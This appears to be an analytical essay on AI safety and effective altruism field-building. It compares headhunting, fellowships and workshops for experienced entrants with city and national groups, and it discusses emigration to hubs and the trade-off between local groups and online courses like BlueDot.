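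It is unclear whether employers need more applicants or better ways of judging the ones they have. One hiring manager regularly saw at least 20 people per round who looked ready to go forward, yet applicants complained that posts stayed empty for months. 80,000 Hours, by contrast, thinks that only a small fraction of applicants usually have what employers want, and that those few tend to get several offers. Headhunting could help a great deal if 80,000 Hours is right, but if the hiring manager's experience is typical, inviting more people to apply will mostly leave more people waiting for jobs.

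Trial periods are one way to assess candidates. Some of MATS's interviewees suggested four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people as a normal fellowship does, though most people with a job could not easily take a month off. A commenter called LeahC described an easier arrangement. LeahC introduces lobbyists with 20 to 40 years' experience to organisations that need help with a particular policy project. The organisation gets expert help and sees how the lobbyist works, and the lobbyist does not have to quit their job or join a movement.

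### Groups organised by profession

Professional groups can give people context while they are still in their old jobs. In 2021 CEA paid for a consulting project that found 30 of these groups and suggested 15 areas for new ones. The resulting series of posts argued that such groups retain people who joined EA at university and might otherwise drift away once they start work. They can also influence careers and donations, and reach more senior people than other groups do.

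The series conceded that university groups seemed particularly good at producing highly engaged EAs. It also warned that a pleasant group might keep members in less useful jobs for longer. All the organisers consulted said their main problem was lack of time.

A year later, Gledhill (2022) reported in *Things I'm curious about city or national groups trying* that the EA Consulting Network, an umbrella for groups at several consulting firms, had placed two people in highly impactful EA roles in two months, and that both said they would not have applied without its encouragement. Two placements are too few to establish a rate, and the network had funding to pay a managing director a salary competitive with consulting. But the two people's statements bear directly on whether they would have applied anyway, which a count of placements doesn't show.

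Gledhill suggested that city and national groups copy the idea by spending an hour a fortnight matching vacancies to members, and give up if nobody had found a job after six months. The trial would take about 13 hours. Jona, replying for the network of working consultants, described plans to recruit future managers through student consultancies as well, in partnership with an organisation that had more than 150 student chapters.

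No professional group receives a Community Building Grant from CEA in 2026, since all 11 grantees are organised by place. Experienced people can instead use services that offer one-on-one advice. Successif, for which Gruban spoke, helps mid-career and senior professionals move into work on AI risk, usually through several calls over a few months. High Impact Professionals does similar work, and Agile for Good connects younger people in EA and AI safety with experienced consultants.

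### Programmes for experienced entrants in late 2026

Several organisations held short events for experienced people in late summer 2026. One of these, Lateral Workshop, ran in Berkeley from 11 to 13 September. Its organisers wanted people who could run an organisation of 30 or more, had deep connections in Washington, or knew cybersecurity or verification. Jacob wrote in *Lateral Workshop applications* that more than 700 people had applied. The organisers enlarged the workshop but still rejected most applicants, including some top candidates for whom they had no room. The headhunting post proposed that Lateral seek out participants instead of waiting for applications. Lateral clearly had enough applicants, but the people a headhunter would most want may not have been among them.

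A few days earlier, BlueDot Impact's *Context Week* had brought 24 people to Lighthaven for four days. Some were new to AI safety and some already worked in it. They read primary sources, argued positions assigned by the organisers, compared strategies and drafted career plans. On the last evening, *Bay Area Experienced Operators -> AI Safety Mixer* in San Francisco offered people with years in finance, law, recruiting or management a chance to hear from safety organisations about their staffing gaps. The listing showed 71 attendees. In London, LISA's *Saturday AI Safety Studio* holds meetups and co-working sessions where mid-career people can try working on real problems alongside people in the field without taking leave from their jobs. It is too early to judge any of these events by the jobs their participants get.

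Longer programmes now pay some entrants much more than a standard fellowship does. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), updated in November, lists a 6- to 24-month MATS residency that pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year. The standard MATS fellowship pays $1,250 a week, which would come to $65,000 over a full year. MATS takes up to 30 residents a year and expects them to pursue their own research agendas, so the residency suits an established researcher better than a manager. Anthropic offers technical leaders a paid research placement of six weeks to six months. The Astra Fellowship in Berkeley pays $8,400 a month for five months and requires no background in AI safety, but its last listed cohort was in January 2026.

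People with other skills have fewer choices. M3, a new fellowship, pays senior security professionals. GovAI, which works on AI governance, has added a London track to its summer 2027 fellowship for people in communications, policy, operations and programme management. Applications closed on 22 November.

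## City and national groups, local jobs and emigration

Most programmes for experienced entrants run in Berkeley or London. A 40-year-old in Budapest or Brisbane who becomes interested in AI safety may have only a city or national group to turn to, and how the group can help depends partly on who is hiring nearby.

### What CEA thinks these groups achieve

By early 2025 CEA had described three ways city and national groups produce value: they help people move into work on important problems, start or strengthen other groups and projects, and provide practical infrastructure such as offices. CEA thought most of the impact came from the first, helping people with their careers. It expected the second kind of work to succeed rarely but sometimes spectacularly, depending on the group's leader. It also thought a group would soon run out of valuable infrastructure to build.

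Its example of career support came from EA DC, the group in Washington. A member working on AI policy said that without the group they would have planned to stay in the city for only a few years, and that the group was the main reason a long career in US policy seemed possible. The group kept someone who was already in the field, so this benefit would not be included in a count of new recruits.

CEA's example of incubation was the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which works on policy to reduce global catastrophic risks. Its co-founder Konrad Seifert said EA Switzerland had sustained a policy working group in Geneva from 2017 through 2019 that essentially became the institute.

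EA Sweden provided infrastructure for six people over 12 months, either by acting as their legal employer or by receiving and administering grants for them. One of them, the researcher Stefan Schubert, said this help had enabled him to secure grants.

CEA said it had cherry-picked these cases, partly because they stood out and were easy to explain, so they cannot show how often groups succeed. It had also found that some of the grant programme's value came from advancing the organisers' own careers. However, promising people may be more likely to become organisers in the first place, as with campus groups.

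National groups can also recruit students indirectly, by helping to start university groups. EA Netherlands found people to start ten university groups in six months, and eight were still active about two years later. *Growing together*, EA Hungary and AI Safety Hungary's report on late 2023 and 2024, describes two less successful attempts to start student groups. One group went dormant after a single course, and the other, in Pécs, ended after a semester because its organisers moved away.

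### How many people want a local group

In about 2023, an organiser argued on the EA Forum that national groups put too much effort into city groups. Of roughly 1,300 people who came to EA London events between 2016 and 2018, about 75% came once and only 10% came four times or more. The organiser thought students, recent graduates and newcomers to a city, who were all looking for friends, were the most likely to join. Others wanted a more useful career but had a family and little free time. The organiser thought national groups could serve them better with career advice, professional networks and introductions.

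A member of the team that runs the EA Survey, a questionnaire for people involved in the movement, replied with data from the survey. In 2022, 44% of respondents belonged to a local group. The figure was 36% in London and 19% in the San Francisco Bay Area, but more than 60% in Washington, Zurich and Oslo. In 2019, when the survey asked people to choose up to three things that kept them involved in EA, 26.8% chose an EA group. More people chose personal contacts (42.6%), but no other option ranked higher.

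These figures are accurate but are weak evidence about city groups in particular, because "local group" includes university groups. The team member said that separating the two would mean sorting many answers by hand. Among everyone interested in EA, the figure is probably below 44%, because people with weak ties to the movement are less likely to fill in its survey. The 2019 question went to people who had stayed, so their answers could not show what would have kept those who left.

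Highly engaged respondents were much more likely than others to be members of a group in 2020 (69% against 31%). Being in a group may have made some of them more engaged, but engaged people also look for groups. Access matters too, since 35% of respondents in 2018 knew of no group near them. Among those who knew of one, only 9% said they did not want to be involved.

Newer figures vary even more between countries. *EA Survey 2024* found group membership of 21.9% in the United States and 25.8% in Britain, while many other countries had 40–80%. Elsey and Moss warn against treating this as a ranking. In a small country, an energetic organiser may get nearly every member to take the survey, and few people outside the group may be interested in EA. Britain and America have more people who joined years ago and no longer need a group to stay involved.

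The critic's practical advice still holds, because a group that offers only socials will miss many people with jobs and children, whatever the true membership rate. Organising by city also does not guarantee an older membership. Rethink Priorities' *Local EA Group Organizers Survey 2019* found that students made up 40% of the average city group.

### What the local job market allows

Even if a group runs an excellent course, there may be few relevant jobs nearby for the people who finish it. They can look for one locally, work remotely, start something themselves or move. In *Why EA Community building*, Gledhill (2023) urged groups to be realistic about this. Gledhill expected most cutting-edge AI work to happen in the United States and thought that being near the Bay Area would probably help safety researchers, though other important work is less tied to a place. Gledhill wrote that immigration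 law makes this unfair, but that a group still needs a clear plan for getting its members to work on the most important problems.

Grants, legal employers and offices can make it easier for researchers to stay. A researcher with a grant and a legal employer in Sweden does not need a Swedish AI safety organisation to hire them. Stan van Wingerden, who co-founded the AI safety organisation Timaeus, said that EA Netherlands' Amsterdam office played a major role in bringing Timaeus's core team together. Van Wingerden had met one of the others at a conference in London, so forming the team also depended on a trip to a hub.

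Nobody seems to have compared how students and settled professionals fare in different kinds of city, so we can only infer the differences from individual cases.

Recruiting professionals looks most valuable in a policy capital. The European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS), which supports field-builders, sought founders for an AI Safety Brussels group because the city had several think tanks working on AI safety but no paid organiser. ENAIS said both the field and the EU's AI Office were short of senior people, and thought courses in Brussels could introduce hundreds of professionals a year to AI safety. An official who already knows the institutions and speaks the right languages might move into AI policy without leaving the city. It is harder for students to enter the field. A former participant in the EU Technical Policy Fellowship said it accepted 12 of about 300 applicants, and that many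 of those accepted then did a six-month internship.

ENAIS also thought a badly run group could do much more harm in Brussels than in most cities, which is a reason to want an experienced leader. gergo (2026) notes in *The Three Pillars* that the main funders of local groups do not count lobbying as field-building, so an organiser in Brussels could use their grants to teach officials but not to lobby them.

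In a hub, both students and professionals can meet employers without moving, but other organisations may already do much of the work of a general group. EA UK considered closing in June 2025, although it had about nine months of funding left. DavidNash (2025), in *DavidNash's Quick takes*, explained that CEA ran the conferences, CEA and Arcadia Impact supported student groups, and London had at least three co-working spaces. One commenter replied that a gifted organiser who held a few hundred conversations a year with newcomers might still be worth about £100,000 (assuming the figure, given without a currency, was in pounds). Another noted that EA UK's own strategy had identified a gap among lawyers. Because students are already well served, a group in London probably adds most by finding professionals whom nobody else is reaching.

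In a city with no AI safety employer, students are better recruits because they can leave after graduating. A 45-year-old with a mortgage has to find remote work, win a grant or start an organisation. But that person may be the better organiser, since they will still be there in three years. The group in Pécs lacked that continuity. It might be sensible for settled professionals to run the group in such a city and to expect many of its students to leave.

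### When the best members leave

EA Edinburgh's organiser wrote in *Small EA Groups and Invisible Impact* that some members felt Oxford was "taking" their best people. The organiser thought this was partly tribal and partly an illusion, because members hear about the work of people who stay and come to meetings but don't see what those who leave are doing. The organiser did not claim that leaving is always better, since someone who stays and recruits others might achieve as much as someone who becomes more productive in a hub.

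The organiser of AI Safety Brisbane replied that there were no AI safety organisations in Brisbane or anywhere else in Australia at the time. Some committed members hoped to work in London or the Bay Area. The group told people openly that it expected turnover, and this had caused no resentment so far. The organiser was considering handovers like those university groups use when leaders graduate.

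A community builder in Hungary believed they were less worried about emigration than most organisers outside the hubs. They expected many people to stay for personal reasons and thought organisers should not push anyone to stay or leave. If most of a group's impact comes from a few people, helping those few do more matters more than keeping them in the country. The organiser also saw value in low-cost local organisations where people could gain experience before joining international ones, though they suspected this would work better in animal welfare than in AI safety.

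*Growing together* reports that 95 people completed at least four sessions of AI Safety Hungary's introductory course in 2024. gergo, who founded the group, estimates that 1–5% of people who take such a course eventually move into EA or AI safety work. At that rate, the 2024 courses would produce about one to five career changes, from a team equivalent to roughly two full-time staff. If an organiser leaves and a successor takes six months to find, the country might lose up to two or three future recruits, or up to five every year if nobody takes over.

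*Changes in Community Dynamics*, written around 2022 by a former organiser of rationality groups, warned that the Bay Area might hire organisers faster than their groups could replace them, and that if enough groups failed together, the supply of people to the hubs would collapse. CEA had even advertised community building as good preparation for jobs elsewhere in the movement. The post includes no count of the groups that had closed. A reader in Philadelphia had once thought ambitious people should stay in their city to support others there, but came to doubt this after seeing how little difference such people seemed to make in Philadelphia.

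Gergő Gáspár, who posts as gergo, has since emigrated himself. He ran EA Hungary and AI Safety Hungary before moving to London, where EA UK appointed him director around the start of 2026 instead of closing. His colleague Milán had taken over as director of EA Hungary in 2024, while Gáspár stayed on as an adviser. If the Hungarian groups keep going, his departure will have done them little harm.

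The overall scale of migration is hard to judge. Elsey and Moss found that 34% of respondents living in Britain and 62% of those in Switzerland came from another country, compared with 12% in the United States. In the 2022 survey, 1.8% of respondents came from India, but less than half that share lived there. But people move for many reasons, and the survey did not establish whether they had belonged to a group before leaving. Most respondents in 2024 still lived outside the major hubs.

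Funders can make the problem worse by how they measure success. CEA chose places to support in 2021 by the number of highly engaged people living there, so a highly engaged member who moved from Budapest to London would have counted towards London instead. *An Elephant in the Community Building room* describes an alternative, "Global EA", which would spread the movement's ideas as widely as possible, including by funding groups in countries that are not major centres of power. Such groups would look much more productive if funders also counted what the groups' former members do abroad.

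### What it costs to enter from outside a hub

Moving abroad is much harder for some people than for others. *A Distributed Approach to European AI Safety Coordination*, a 2025 proposal from an organiser planning to work in Zurich, calls London the only significant hub in Europe and says Britain has made it much harder for other Europeans to travel and work there. A student may be able to wait for a visa or spend a summer abroad on a stipend, while a parent may also have to find a school and work out whether their partner can get a job.

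Someone who entered AI safety after 15 years as an editor in Russian-language media, and now lives in the United States, described how these obstacles combine. Free online material helps with knowledge but not with contacts. People who watch a conference from home hear the talks but miss the conversations that lead to work. Attending in person may require a visa, unpaid leave and a ticket priced for richer countries, and travel grants are often easier for students to use. Employers may also mistake an unfamiliar style of argument in a second language for poor reasoning.

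The editor thought foreign credentials were an easier problem than the lack of a professional network, because a good public project can partly make up for them, while nobody can build a network alone. The editor proposed small paid projects that people could do alongside a job, and mentoring and discussion groups designed to work remotely. This is one person's experience, but it explains why a transition grant or an online course may not be enough by itself, because people still need contacts and may also need a visa.

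Local groups can help members make contacts by getting them to conferences. The Hungarian groups recorded 68 attendances by their members at EA conferences (one of them online) between September 2023 and November 2024. The groups themselves estimated that about 45 of these attendances would not have happened without them, including 16 of 18 at the 2024 Berlin conference but only about 3 of 12 at the London one that year.

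### Local groups and online courses

BlueDot Impact had about 2,500 people on its online courses in 2024 and hoped for 10,000 in 2025. Experienced field-builders and grantmakers often ask people who propose a local course why they do not send participants to BlueDot instead. In *Why not just send people to Bluedot*, gergo (2025) considers this suggestion one of the most harmful ideas in the community.

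Part of gergo's answer is that BlueDot cannot take everyone. In March 2025 it was accepting 47% of applicants to its governance course and 28% to its alignment course, and anyone who missed a deadline could wait months for the next round. Some people took AI Safety Hungary's course because BlueDot had rejected them or they had missed its deadline. gergo also argues that running a group teaches organisers to run bigger projects. He lists about a dozen that grew out of local groups, among them MATS, SPAR and BlueDot itself, which came from EA Cambridge. About half came from university groups, so the list supports student organising as much as city and national groups. It also leaves out groups that produced no such projects.

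He concedes that most people should still go to BlueDot unless a local group can serve them well. BlueDot particularly wants experienced professionals, who may expect a formal, well-run course, while a younger person may be happy with a rougher one. This weakens the case for using local groups as the main route for professionals, since a senior civil servant may not come back after finding a student reading from a script in a borrowed classroom.

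ENAIS hopes that experienced people will lead more of the groups, because they are better placed to attract others like them. It prefers to give hands-on help to founders who might organise for at least 20 hours a week, but is willing to help mid-career and senior people who can do less. It is plausible that experienced leaders bring in experienced members, but ENAIS gave no results to show this. Leading a group is also a lot to ask of experienced people, who are scarce and whom employers want for other work.

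Teaching does not have to be local. AI Safety Hungary moved its courses online in 2024 to save money and reach people outside Budapest. Completion rates stayed about the same, though staff thought participants probably felt less part of a community. AI Safety Collab handles applications, scheduling and facilitator training for many groups. It planned a five-week course for early 2026 and reported that 54% of participants in recent rounds had finished. According to gergo, volunteers had earlier put about 400 people through the programme for the price of a Zoom subscription.

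That leaves local organisers free to follow up with the most promising participants. gergo advises contacting them individually, suggesting particular openings and checking in every four to six months, even after they have found a job. AI Safety Hungary admitted that it had not done this consistently, partly for lack of time. Patrick Gruban, replying to DavidNash, thought one international organisation could hold such conversations remotely for several countries and save the cost of separate directors. It could, for instance, hire an Italian speaker to advise people in Italy. But a remote adviser would find it harder to know which ministry in Rome was hiring, and could not provide desk space.

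*A Distributed Approach* proposes that volunteers start city groups, that successful city groups grow into national organisations, and that these eventually form an international network. It argues that people stay interested when they can meet regularly in their own language. AI Safety Bulgaria instead started with online courses for the whole country in 2024 and only later organised in person in Sofia. That may suit a small country better, since there might be enough interested people to fill a course nationwide but not in any one city.

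Gledhill thought an EA group would make less difference by recruiting the same people as an existing AI safety group, since they would probably have joined anyway. It could look for people the AI safety group was not trying to reach, because the world's most pressing problems need more than machine learning experts. Gledhill also recommended fewer socials and more courses and discussions. Milena Canzler, a commenter, objected that a community also helps people stick with a high-impact career, especially if their colleagues have different values. Dividing recruitment this way would be hard in Hungary, where the EA and AI safety groups share most of their staff and several people have taken both groups' courses.
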